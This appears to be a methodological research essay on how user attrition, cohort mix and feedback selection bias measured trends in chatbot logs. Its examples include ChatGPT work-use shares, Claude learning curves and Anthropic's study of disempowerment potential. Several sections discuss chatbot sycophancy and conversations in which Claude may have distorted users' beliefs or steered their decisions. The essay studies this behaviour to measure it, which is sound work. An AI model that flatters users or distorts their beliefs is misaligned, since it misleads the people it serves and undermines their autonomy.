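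Hicke and Tomlinson did not measure flattery, and most of their measures concern what users typed. If Microsoft had released a version that praised everyone twice as often, users' requests might have stayed the same, and these measures would not have shown the change. The study is still useful for interpreting a rise in flattery, because it suggests that the average user's requests change slowly. But as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge, opposite changes in two people's requests cancel out in an average. To learn about flattery, researchers would need to label the chatbot's replies in the same histories.

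### Comparing users only with themselves

The simplest way to keep the mix of people constant is to use a balanced panel, which includes only people present in every period. In the thousand-user example, a balanced panel over six months gives the correct within-user change of 0, but it discards more than 80% of the people who signed up.

User fixed effects are a regression method that can use everyone who appears at least twice. Imbens and Wooldridge (2007), in *Missing Data*, set out a general version for samples that people enter and leave. The simplest version for flattery is

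*yᵢₜ = cᵢ + ηₜ + uᵢₜ*

Here *yᵢₜ* is the share of user *i*'s chats in month *t* that contain flattery. *cᵢ* is that user's constant level, *ηₜ* is the change common to all users since the first month, and *uᵢₜ* is whatever else made that month unusual for that user. The regression removes *cᵢ* by subtracting each user's average over the months they were present from their monthly shares, and it estimates *ηₜ* from the remaining variation.

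None of the thousand users' rates ever changes, so the subtraction leaves nothing and the estimate of *ηₜ* is 0 in every month, even though the logged average climbs. The estimate would still be 0 if the rarely flattered users had left faster, or if new people had joined every month. Imbens and Wooldridge show that presence in the sample may depend on *cᵢ* in any way. The method does require *uᵢₜ* to average zero, given the user's level and full record of presence and absence.

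### When people leave because of their own trend

That requirement fails if people leave because of how their own experience is changing. Suppose all users start with flattery in 25% of their chats. For half of them, the rate rises by 10 points in the second month, and they stay. For the other half, it would have fallen by 10 points, but they leave before the second month's chats appear in the log. The average change across all users would be 0. User fixed effects and a balanced panel both give +10, because only the people whose rate rose appear in both months.

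Whether +10 is wrong depends on the question. Studies of ageing face a similar choice when participants die. *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death* (Wen, Muniz Terrera and Seaman, 2017) explains that standard corrections that treat death like any other dropout describe an imaginary cohort in which nobody can die, and that an average over those still alive may be more meaningful. Likewise, a researcher who wants to know how much flattery current users receive can ignore what the leavers would have received, but one who wants to know whether the model became more flattering towards the people who signed up has to account for the leavers' missing chats.

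If people leave only after their rate has visibly changed, a researcher can estimate a separate trend for each user and average the trends over everyone, including those who later left. But removing a separate trend for each person takes at least three periods of data on that person (Imbens and Wooldridge, 2007, *Linear Panel Data Models*). People who leave after one or two months therefore contribute nothing to the average, and they may be the ones who disliked the product most.

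Imbens and Wooldridge also describe two checks for this kind of problem. The first adds an indicator to the regression for whether the user is present in the next period. If the indicator has a significant effect, people tend to leave after unusual months. The second lets the estimated effects differ by how many periods a person appears in. Applied to a trend over time, this is a formal version of Barbosa and colleagues' lifespan groups. Neither check would work in the two-month example, because everyone who left appears only once.

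Users who leave after an unusual month distort the estimates less if the log covers enough periods. In *Inference for Fixed Effects Estimators when Panels are Unbalanced*, Czarnowske and Stammann (2026) allow departures to depend both on users' fixed traits and on their past outcomes, as when someone leaves out of embarrassment after a gushing month. The ordinary estimates are then biased, but they derive a correction that removed most of the bias in their simulations. Their theory assumes that the numbers of people and periods are both large and grow in proportion. A log with millions of users and twelve monthly averages is far from meeting that assumption, although weekly averages would bring it a little closer.

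Their correction doesn't cover people whose presence in a month depends on what is happening to them that month. Suppose everyone tries a new chatbot in the first month, but six months later people open it only when they are in a personal crisis. In any month, a random fifth of people are in a crisis. Flattery appears in 40% of chats during a crisis and in 10% of chats otherwise. The people present in both months had an average rate of 16% in the first and 40% in the sixth. The increase in their logged chats is real, but the rate of flattery in each situation hasn't changed, and crises are no more common than before. Okubo (2026), in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, cites a 1970 result by Williams and Mallows on a similar problem in surveys. If the chance of responding depends on the characteristic under study and changes between interviews, the first and second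 interviews can give systematically different estimates even if the researchers keep only people who answered both.

A comparison group does not necessarily help either. A developer might give an update to some users and subtract the change in flattery among the others from the change among those who received it. *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection* (2024) shows that this estimate of the average effect on recipients is generally biased if the outcome (here, flattery) influences who remains in the data. The bias can persist even if the update itself does not influence who remains.

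Survey researchers often deal with attrition by drawing a refreshment sample, a new random sample from the original population at a later date. New sign-ups in a chatbot log can't serve as one, since later arrivals may differ from earlier ones, as they did on Reddit. Researchers would have to sample from everyone who signed up in the original period, including those who left, and persuade some of the leavers to use the chatbot again.

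## ChatGPT and Claude: comparing accounts by sign-up date

On Copilot, new arrivals seemed to account for most of the change over time, but *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. The study sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one user message from each. A language model then judged whether each message was probably part of someone's job, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

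Work accounted for 47% of ChatGPT messages in June 2024 and 27% a year later. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1,911 million. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, attributed work's falling share mainly to changing use within each sign-up cohort rather than to a change in who was signing up.

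### Who can enter a cohort and who can leave it

The evidence is a chart of the non-work share over time. Its first line covers everyone who started using ChatGPT by the end of June 2024, each further line adds the people who joined in the next quarter, and a separate line covers all users. Later joiners used ChatGPT less for work, but the non-work share also rose among the earliest users, whose line stays very close to the line for all users. If newcomers had caused the shift, the earliest users would have stayed at about 47% work.

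This is good evidence that newcomers were not the main cause, although the overlap between groups makes the lines look more alike than the people are. The line for all users includes the early users, so

*share among all − share among early users = (1 − early users' share of messages) × (share among later joiners − share among early users)*

If early users still sent 60% of all messages, for instance, a 2-point gap between the lines would mean a 5-point difference between early users and later joiners, which is still small compared with a 20-point fall.

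Grouping accounts by sign-up date keeps later users out of a cohort, because nobody can join the June 2024 cohort in 2025. But as with the Reddit cohorts, users can still leave. Suppose a cohort has 1,000 ChatGPT users who all send the same number of messages. Half of them use it for work in 80% of their messages and the other half in 14%, so 47% of the cohort's messages are for work. If 377 of the heavy work users leave and everyone else stays, that share falls to 27%, even though nobody's habits have changed.

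Departures that lopsided are unlikely, especially as ChatGPT's first cohort was sending more messages in 2025 than ever before, so most of the fall probably came from people who stayed. But their habits may have changed less than the logs suggest, because the study covered only consumer plans. When an employer buys a company subscription, its staff may move their work chats there and keep their own accounts for personal use. The consumer log would then show them using ChatGPT less for work, even if their total work use hadn't changed. Chatterji and colleagues suggested a similar reason for the fall in technical help from 12% of use to about 5% in a year, which was that programmers may have moved to coding agents and other tools outside ChatGPT.

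### Active users or everyone who signed up

Another chart by Chatterji and colleagues shows messages per weekly active user. The number rose within every cohort, which they attributed both to better models and to users slowly discovering new uses. But because the average counts only active users, it also rises when light users leave, as it did on Reddit.

For example, suppose 300 people in a cohort of 1,000 send ten messages a day and the other 700 send two. The average is 4.4 messages per person. A year later, 250 of the heavy users and 150 of the light users remain, each sending as many messages a day as before. The average per active user is now 7.0, an increase of 59%, while the cohort's daily total has fallen from 4,400 messages to 2,800.

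The lines also start late. Each value is an average over the previous 90 days, and the first comes 90 days after the cohort's sign-up quarter ends. Someone who joined in January 2023 and quit in February therefore left before the period the first value covers.

A third chart, which shows total messages by sign-up date, is a better check on whether people used ChatGPT more. The first cohort's total declined somewhat during 2023, began to grow again in late 2024 and reached its highest level in 2025. The cohort's size is fixed, so its total is proportional to messages per person who ever signed up, counting people who left as zero. Departures can only lower the total, so the increase must have come from people who sent more messages or returned after a break.

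This solution works only for the amount of use. A user who has left counts as sending zero messages, but has no work share or flattery rate to include in an average.

### Users and chats left out of the sample

Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages, gave their age as under 18, or used ChatGPT without logging in. They also removed deleted conversations and all conversations from closed or banned accounts. But the daily totals cover all messages on consumer plans, so the figure of 716 million work messages depends on the assumption that the excluded users were like the others.

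Closing an account can affect the data differently from no longer using it. A user who stops using ChatGPT still appears in the months when he was active. If OpenAI removed closed accounts when it drew the sample, a user who closed his account in May 2025 would also be missing from June 2024. Removing such users from both the earlier and later months reduces how much the mix of users in the log changes over time, but makes the log less representative of everyone who started using ChatGPT.

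These exclusions may have little effect on the measured split between work and other uses. They are more worrying for a study of flattery, since people may be especially likely to delete conversations that embarrassed them or to close an account because of how the chatbot behaved.

### One week of Claude conversations

At any given date, people who had joined ChatGPT earlier used it more for work than those who had joined later. An analyst with only one week of logs might conclude that people use it more for work as they gain experience, although every cohort used it less for work over time.

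To study experience with Claude, its developer Anthropic compared accounts at least six months old with newer ones. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a report in the company's Economic Index series, used conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. People with older accounts were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. They were also more likely to refine an answer over several rounds and less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction. Personal use made up 38% of conversations among people who had signed up a year earlier and 44% among the newest users.

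The main result was about whether a conversation succeeded, which Claude itself judged. Anthropic estimated the gap in success between older and newer accounts with three sets of controls.

| Conversations compared | Advantage of older accounts |
|---|---|
| All conversations | About 5 points |
| Conversations about the same narrowly defined task | About 3 points |
| Same task, also adjusting for model, type of use and country | About 4 points |

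The raw gap could arise because experienced users bring tasks that Claude is good at. The task controls address this by comparing older and newer accounts within clusters of similar requests, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies. The full set of controls also adjusts for which Claude model people chose, where they lived, and whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use.

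Controlling for task may remove some real learning. People may gradually learn which jobs Claude does well and stop bringing it the others, and a comparison within tasks misses that useful skill. The controls also may not make the requests or the users fully comparable. Two requests for a company valuation can differ greatly in difficulty, and experienced Claude users may already have been better at valuing companies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool and found that Claude did more work per instruction when the person had more expertise in the subject. That expertise may come from a career rather than from months of using Claude.

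None of the controls can account for people who had already left. Each control changes which of that week's conversations the regression compares, but someone who signed up in August and gave up in October had no conversations that week, whatever the task or country. The controls hold the task constant, but holding the person constant would require user fixed effects and logs from more than one week.

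Anthropic reported that users with older accounts collaborate more, attempt harder tasks and still succeed more often, and that the most obvious differences between the groups don't explain their success. It reasonably offered learning by doing as one possible explanation. It also warned of "an inherent survivorship bias", because people who signed up a year earlier and were still using Claude may have been the ones getting good results, and said that early adopters may be more technical. The newer group may also have been unusual that week, since Anthropic noted that a rise in sign-ups beginning around February had brought in more casual users.

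### How much learning could be survivorship

A short calculation gives an idea of the possible bias. Suppose that nobody's success rate ever changes, and that new users start out just as the older users did. The gap between older and newer accounts is then the difference between the people who stayed and everyone who started:

*gap = (1 − share retained) × (stayers' initial success − leavers' initial success)*

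The formula comes from writing everyone's initial success as a weighted average of the stayers' and the leavers'. Anthropic's report does not give retention rates, so the rates in the table are assumptions. The other columns show how many percentage points apart stayers and leavers would have to start to produce each gap without any learning.

| Share retained (assumed) | For a 3-point gap | For a 4-point gap | For a 5-point gap |
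|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 50% | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.6 |

If half of users stay, an initial difference of 8 points is enough to explain the 4-point gap that remained with full controls. If only a fifth stay, 5 points are enough. The difference would have to exist among people with similar tasks, since the controls already account for differences between tasks.

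An 8-point difference requires only a weak link between success and staying. Suppose 60% of first conversations succeed and half of all users stay. An 8-point difference then means that 53% of users stay after a successful first conversation and 45% stay after a failed one. If a fifth of users stay and the difference is 5 points, the figures are 21% and 18%. It would not be surprising if a failed first conversation put off that many people.

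*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chatbots, provides some loosely related evidence. The 114 respondents who used ChatGPT daily reported higher satisfaction than the 25 who used it less often, but the survey couldn't establish whether satisfaction led people to use ChatGPT more. It also reached only current users, and the paper notes that survivorship bias might raise ChatGPT's ratings because dissatisfied users had already left.

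The initial difference needed between stayers and leavers is larger than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, accounts in the newer Claude group could be almost six months old, so some leavers had already gone. If half of all users eventually leave and half of those leavers are already missing from the newer group, it has two future stayers for every future leaver. A 4-point gap then requires an initial difference of 12 points instead of 8. Second, the log counts conversations, not people. If stayers made up half of the users but had two-thirds of the early conversations, the required difference would again be 12 points.

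The bias could also run the other way. Someone who gets a good birthday poem and never returns has a perfect success rate, while someone with a difficult research project may fail often and keep coming back. If leavers had initially succeeded 8 points more often than stayers and half of users stayed, survivorship bias would understate learning by 4 points, and the true improvement would be 8 points.

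Anthropic could test this if it still has the earlier data. It would take everyone who signed up in, say, August 2025 and compare how often first-month conversations succeeded for those who were still active in February and those who weren't. It could compare how often flattery occurred in the same way.

### Tenure, date and sign-up date

Even with complete records and no departures, a researcher would still face the age-period-cohort problem. A person's tenure equals today's date minus their sign-up date, so data on all three contain only two independent pieces of information.

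Here is a hypothetical log of flattery rates in which nobody leaves:

| Sign-up month | Rate in January | Rate in February | Rate in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 22% | 24% |
| February | – | 22% | 24% |
| March | – | – | 24% |

The simplest explanation is that the model became 2 points more flattering each month. But every number in the table would be the same if the model had not changed, memory had added 2 points for each month of a person's use, and each month's new users had started 2 points higher than the previous month's because they asked for different things.

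More generally, suppose the rate is

*a × tenure + b × date + c × sign-up date*

plus a constant. Adding any number *k* to *a* and *c*, and subtracting it from *b*, leaves every prediction the same, because tenure − date + sign-up date is always zero. Collecting more data doesn't help. The problem affects only steady, straight-line trends, however. A sudden jump for all users on the day of an update would still be visible, as would learning that took place mostly in the first two weeks after sign-up.

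The two companies' studies measured different combinations of these effects. Within a cohort, tenure and date advance together, so the ChatGPT lines give their combined effect, *a + b*. Chatterji and colleagues credited the growth in messages to both better models (a date effect) and users' discoveries (a tenure effect), but the cohort lines don't show how much each contributed. User fixed effects don't separate the two either, because each month that passes also adds a month to a person's tenure.

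Within a single week, the date is constant, so an extra month of tenure means signing up a month earlier. The Claude comparison therefore gives *a − c*, which is learning plus any decline in initial success from one cohort to the next. If Claude's early adopters were more skilled than later users, as Anthropic suggested they might be, that alone would create a gap.

Separating the effects requires an assumption or evidence from outside the log. A developer could send the same prompts to every version of a model, much as Kirgis and colleagues did with ChatGPT-5, and use the results to estimate *b*. This assumes that nothing else about the date matters, which isn't always true. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Once people start to leave, the tenure effect also includes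 survivorship, so a positive *a* can mean that people improved or that the less successful ones gave up.

### Later reports

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) has since followed individual accounts from sign-up, using a 0.1% sample of users who created accounts between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, with their activity up to the end of May. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

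This comes closer to measuring within-user change than the earlier cohort lines do, but its meaning depends on how OpenAI treated accounts that stopped sending messages. The sample excluded people who sent nothing in the 28 days after creating an account, but the published notes don't explain whether people who stopped later counted as zero. If they did, and 40% of accounts were still active after six months (an assumed figure), those accounts would have to send an average of 3.75 times as many messages as the average new account to produce a 50% increase overall. If OpenAI dropped them, much of the increase could come from removing people whose use was already declining.

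The six-month figure also includes only accounts opened by about the end of November, because later accounts were not yet six months old. The number of tasks tried is cumulative, so it cannot fall. If a person asks for recipes every week and a translation twice a year, their count will eventually include translation even though their habits haven't changed.

OpenAI also publishes regular statistics on ChatGPT use under the name Signals. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*, work made up 32.2% of consumer messages in September 2026. That is higher than the 27% that Chatterji and colleagues found for June 2025, but the two series differ too much to show that the decline has reversed. Although both use the same instructions for classifying messages, information seeking made up 18.3% of messages in June 2025 in Signals and about 24% in mid-2025 in the earlier study. OpenAI gave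 no reason for the discrepancy. It may be because Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each sampled conversation, while Signals samples messages directly, which may give long conversations more weight.

Outside researchers can't repeat the cohort analysis with OpenAI's Signals statistics. The first release divides messages by month, topic, age group, subscription plan, US state and other categories, but not by sign-up date. *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026 and offers similar breakdowns.

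In *Learning curves*, Anthropic expected to separate learning from cohort differences and survivorship more cleanly over time. A later Economic Index report linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to a few weeks of their Claude use in May and June 2026. It dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions and did not follow accounts over time. Among the remaining users, Anthropic treated tenure as a rough measure of enthusiasm, because it distinguishes early adopters from later ones. The March report had used tenure as a measure of experience. Both uses are reasonable, but tenure in a single snapshot cannot separate enthusiasm from experience.

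In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the company's own staff over time and found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Comparing the same people over time removes stable differences in skill, but the tools were improving during the same period, and employees of an AI company are far less free to stop using its product than ordinary customers are.

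In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies, each using roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May. To protect users' privacy, the groups received only categories and the percentage of conversations in each, so they couldn't check whether the same people appeared in both months.

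## Claude feedback data: a rise in disempowerment potential without user histories

Anthropic's researchers have also had to study change over time without knowing which conversations came from the same person. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often conversations with Claude could distort users' beliefs or lead them to judge and act against their own values. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Unlike a shift from work to personal use, this rise is undesirable in itself, so it matters whether Claude changed, its users changed, or the data came from different people.

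### What the classifiers counted

The study defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, Sharma and colleagues measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could plausibly have one of these effects. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that the neighbours are spying on him, judge whether a user's partner is "toxic", or write messages that a user sends word for word to an ex.

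They also tracked four "amplifying factors": treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major upheaval in the user's life. These factors are not disempowering in themselves but tend to accompany disempowering conversations.

Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations with little relevance, such as pure coding help, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. Sycophancy, in the form of flattering or uncritical validation, was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The main trend counts only moderate and severe cases, so an error of one level can move a conversation into or out of the count. However, the same classifiers assessed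 every month's conversations, so a constant error would distort the measured rate more than its trend.

### Half a million rated conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers could not sample them from a year earlier. They instead used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps feedback for five years, but when a user deletes a conversation, the company removes it from its systems within 30 days.

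The sample contained 563,612 rated interactions, with about 42,857 from each month from October 2024 through October 2025 and 6,475 from part of November. Equal monthly samples make each month's rate about equally precise, but they don't reflect how many ratings users gave each month. If the share of conversations with disempowerment potential doubles, we can't tell from the sample whether such conversations became twice as common or people stopped rating half of the others.

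The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most steeply from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. By November, about 5% showed mild potential for reality distortion. Vulnerability increased the most of the four amplifying factors, with moderate cases reaching about 4%. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude reached about 1% in August and then became somewhat less common.

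### Holding the topics fixed

One possible cause of the rise was a change in what people discussed. Disempowerment potential is much more common in conversations about relationships or mental health than in those about software, and all six of the riskiest topics became more common among rated conversations. But Sharma and colleagues found that the rates within those topics had also risen, so the change in topics could not explain the whole increase.

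The rise probably wasn't confined to the riskiest topics either. Software's monthly share of the ratings had a correlation of −0.92 with the rate of disempowerment potential within software conversations. Software's share was falling, so the rate within it was probably rising. For mental health, the same correlation was +0.92. The researchers noted that this would fit a preference among users for such conversations, but two series that both climb over 14 months will be strongly correlated whatever the reason.

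Rising rates within topics don't show how much of the overall increase the topic mix caused. Direct standardisation answers that by applying each period's rates to one fixed mix of topics. Here is an invented example, in which "flagged" means that a conversation has moderate or severe disempowerment potential:

| Topic | Share of chats, 2024 | Flagged, 2024 | Share of chats, 2025 | Flagged, 2025 |
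|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal matters | 20% | 5% | 40% | 8% |
| Everything else | 80% | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| All chats | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 3.8% |

With the 2024 topic mix, the 2025 rates give 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.4%, so 0.6 points of the 2-point rise remain. With the 2025 mix, the rate goes from 2.6% to 3.8%, and 1.2 points remain. The answers differ because the topic that became riskier also became more common, and an analyst should report which mix they used. The calculation also requires topics that don't overlap, whereas a conversation in the Claude data could belong to several. Sharma and colleagues did not calculate a standardised rate.

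Even a perfect standardisation would hold only the topics fixed. Suppose two kinds of people discuss personal matters with Claude. Some want help wording a birthday message, and 2% of their chats are flagged. Others want to know whether to leave their husband or wife, and 20% of theirs are flagged. If the second group's share of personal chats grows from a sixth to a third, the rate for personal matters rises from 5% to 8%, as in the table, even though neither Claude nor anyone's chats have changed. Splitting personal matters into finer topics would help in this case, but two people who both ask about divorce can still differ in how much they want Claude to decide for them.

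### Who clicks the thumbs

Feedback data are selected twice, because people must both keep using the chatbot and choose to rate it. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google and found ratings in only 2% of conversations. When so few conversations are rated, small changes in who rates them can have a large effect on the sample.

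Research on online reviews describes the same two layers of selection. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) distinguishes acquisition bias, which arises because people who expect to like a product are the ones who get it, from underreporting bias, which arises because people with middling experiences rarely write reviews. For Claude, acquisition bias resembles selection into using the product, and underreporting bias is selection into giving feedback.

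The effect of the second layer is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of flagged chats divided by the number of others:

*odds among rated chats = odds among all chats × (rating rate of flagged chats ÷ rating rate of other chats)*

Suppose 3% of all chats are flagged, and users rate 1% of both flagged and unflagged chats. Then 3% of rated chats are flagged. If users start rating only 0.5% of unflagged chats but still rate 1% of flagged ones, the flagged share of rated chats rises to 5.8%, even though the chats themselves haven't changed.

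Sharma and colleagues also classified 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations from one week in December 2025, which gives a rough idea of how much rated conversations differ from typical ones. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about 1.7% of the random sample had mild potential for reality distortion, compared with about 5% of rated conversations a month earlier. Moderate vulnerability appeared in about 1.8%, compared with 4%. These gaps show why the researchers warned against treating rates in the two samples as interchangeable.

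A constant threefold excess would not affect the trend. But if the excess was only one and a half times in late 2024, its growth to threefold would by itself have doubled the rate among rated conversations. There is no random sample from 2024 to rule this out.

Reweighting the ratings by topic is a partial remedy. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, start from a version of direct standardisation that weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of the rated ones. This works if, within a topic, whether people rate a conversation doesn't depend on its quality. They tested several models, some of which allowed for happy and unhappy users clicking at different rates, on a public dataset with simulated ratings. Without outside information about those rates, the models missed the true average quality by 22 to 33 percentage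 points. Rough information about how often people click each thumb cut the error to between 4 and 13 points. The ratings alone were not enough because many combinations of quality and clicking habits produce the same ratings.

### Why flagged conversations got more thumbs-up

In the Claude sample, 79.8% of ratings were thumbs-up. The rate was higher in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds of distortion. It was well below average where users had apparently acted on Claude's advice or judgements against their own values, as many of them expressed regret. But users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave more thumbs-up than average.

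This is reasonable evidence that many people like such conversations at the time, but weaker evidence about everyone who had one. Suppose that of 100 people with flagged conversations, 10 are delighted and click thumbs-up, 2 click thumbs-down, and 30 feel uneasy and close the window without rating it. The approval rate is 83%, even though uneasy users outnumber delighted ones three to one. If the uneasy users don't return, later feedback will include even fewer of them. Nam and colleagues found a weak link of this kind among Google's developers. Those who had written more negative messages to the assistant were slightly less likely to use it in the following four weeks (a correlation of 0.15 between positive sentiment and returning).

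Timing also accounts for a little of the difference. Users approved of conversations in general more often in later months, when flagged conversations were more common. If flagged conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards, and users approved of them as often as of other conversations in the same month, their overall approval rate would still be about 1 percentage point above average. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this effect.

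### Rival explanations for the rise

The steepest part of the rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A change in the model should affect all its users at once, but the rise took several months, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that the releases alone could not fully explain it. Anthropic also reported that sycophancy had been declining from one generation of Claude to the next. The new models could still have contributed, because people may gradually have longer and more personal conversations with a more capable model, and may defer to it more even if it flatters them less.

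Anthropic has a method that could test the models separately from their users. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic had newer models continue real conversations that users had shared as feedback and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. Having 2025 models continue conversations from 2024 would show whether the newer models responded worse to the same people. The conversations would have to be chosen at random, because if researchers chose only those in which the old model had done badly, the new one could look better just because some of the old model's bad responses were due to chance.

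Users may instead have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings. Either could explain the large increase in vulnerability. Users' lives could also have actually got worse, but Sharma and colleagues thought this unlikely because they saw no reason to expect a clear trend in how vulnerable people were.

The last explanation is that Claude made fewer simple mistakes. If people stop complaining about broken code, conversations about their marriages become a larger share of the feedback without becoming more common. The monthly approval figures allow a rough check. Thumbs-down fell from 24.3% of ratings in October 2024 to 16.3% a year later. If the whole fall came from complaints about unflagged conversations that people no longer needed to make, about 10 of every 100 original ratings would have disappeared. That would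 raise a flagged rate of 4% to only 4.4%. Most of the fall in thumbs-down also came before May 2025, while the flagged rate rose mainly afterwards. For May to October, the same calculation gives a rise from 4% to 4.1%.

Missing complaints therefore explain little of the rise on their own. But programmers may also have stopped giving thumbs-up to working code once they took it for granted. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down for code became rarer together, the flagged share would grow while the approval rate stayed the same. Software's falling share of the ratings fits this explanation, but a shift away from code can't explain why rates rose within mental health or relationships.

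### What a user code would separate

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company unlinks feedback from the user's identity before using it and doesn't combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects people who share very private conversations, but it also means that analysts can't tell whether fifty ratings came from one person or from fifty.

The published margins of error may therefore be too narrow, because Sharma and colleagues calculated them by resampling interactions as if they were independent. In a month with 42,857 ratings, a rate of 1% has a margin of about 0.1 percentage points if every rating comes from a different person. If each person with flagged conversations contributed ten of them, the margin would be about 0.3 points. The wider margin probably wouldn't overturn the main trend, but small changes in rare behaviours could fall within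 it.

Anthropic could label every rating with a random code that stays the same for each account from month to month and reveals no name or email address. The table shows what the feedback would then look like under each explanation.

| Explanation | Pattern in the coded ratings | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| More vulnerable people started giving ratings | New raters have higher rates, while repeat raters stay the same | None to detect the change in raters |
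| The same people disclosed more | Rates rise among repeat raters | Tests of each model on the same conversations |
| Newer models responded worse | Rates rise among repeat raters | Tests of each model on the same conversations |
| People stopped rating ordinary chats | Rates rise among repeat raters | The same people's unrated chats |

The code would separate the arrival of new raters from changes in repeat raters' feedback, as user fixed effects do. It would not separate the other three explanations from one another, and it could not distinguish people whose lives had become harder from people who had become more willing to talk about their lives.

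The data might also include few repeat raters to compare. The 372 developers in the Google study rated about 120 conversations in nine weeks, or roughly one for every three developers. People who rate Claude often enough to appear in several periods are likely to be unusual, as are people who volunteer their logs.

Ordinary conversations would be a better basis, and researchers would not need to keep the text for a year. They could classify a random sample each month and store only the totals. This would remove the bias from who chooses to give feedback, but not the effect of changes in who uses Claude. To follow individuals, they could store each user's monthly counts of all chats and flagged chats under a random code. Anthropic can already tell users apart over short periods, since its study of personal guidance reduced a million conversations from March and April 2026 to about 639,000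 by keeping one per user. Following people for a year would be more intrusive, because a record of the months in which someone was in crisis is sensitive even without a name.

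## Logs from power users, donors and people who were harmed

Anthropic could not link its feedback ratings to individual users. OpenAI did link conversations to users in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), but it chose whom to follow by how much they talked. The study covered Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak to ChatGPT and it answers aloud. Anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 users by voice messages on any one day joined the "power user" group and stayed in it until the study ended.

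Automatic classifiers checked each voice conversation for emotional cues, such as a user seeking comfort or ChatGPT using a pet name. These cues appeared more often in power users' conversations than in those of randomly chosen voice users, in some cases more than twice as often. Even so, most power users rarely or never had conversations with a given cue, while a small number had it in over half of their conversations.

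Phang and colleagues looked for changes over three months among about 6,000 power users who mainly spoke English. For each user and each cue, they calculated the daily share of conversations with the cue and fitted a straight line through these shares. They reported the slopes for people with at least 14 days of use, roughly half the group. Most lines were flat or falling, and a minority rose.

### What a day in the top 1,000 does to a trend

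The entry rule leaves out what people did before they qualified. Suppose a woman seeks comfort in 5% of her chats in October and 30% in December, joins the group in December and stays at 30%. Her line starts in December, so it is flat and misses the earlier rise. Phang and colleagues acknowledged that their rule may bias the results, because they began to assess people only after heavy use. If OpenAI still had the earlier conversations, it could start each line at the user's first voice chat.

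The rule also selects people who were having an unusual day. How much someone talks on a given day depends partly on their habits and partly on what happened that day, and only the habits carry over to later days. People chosen for an extreme day therefore tend to be closer to their own average afterwards, which is called regression toward the mean.

Phang and colleagues selected people by how many messages they sent, so regression toward the mean affects emotional cues only if people's chats are more emotional on days when they talk more. That seems plausible. Suppose everyone has a bad day one day in ten. On bad days they talk enough to enter the group and seek comfort in 40% of their chats. On other days they talk less and seek comfort in 10%. Everyone therefore enters at 40% but averages 13% on later days. Even if nobody's habits change, a line fitted to 14 days of use, starting with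 the entry day, falls by about 10 percentage points from start to end. A line fitted to 90 days falls by just under 2 points.

Leaving out the entry day would remove this bias if bad days came at random. If they come in spells, the next few days are also likely to be bad, so a longer gap between selection and measurement is safer. The bias is probably stronger for people who joined the group late. Someone who first qualified in the eighth week had missed the top 1,000 on every earlier day, so the day they qualified was probably exceptional, unless they had only just started using voice chats.

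Both effects make flat or falling lines more likely, so the result is weak evidence that heavy use doesn't make people's chats more emotional. Among about 3,000 people, some lines will also rise by chance, especially if they are based on only 14 days. Lerman's shuffling test could check for this by randomly reordering each person's days. If that produced just as many steep rises, chance would be enough to explain the rising group. Even a real rise could have a cause outside ChatGPT, and Phang and colleagues noted that they knew too little about users' lives to tell.

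The researchers discussed regression toward the mean in the randomised trial they ran alongside the log study. On all four measures of well-being, high initial scores tended to fall and low ones tended to rise.

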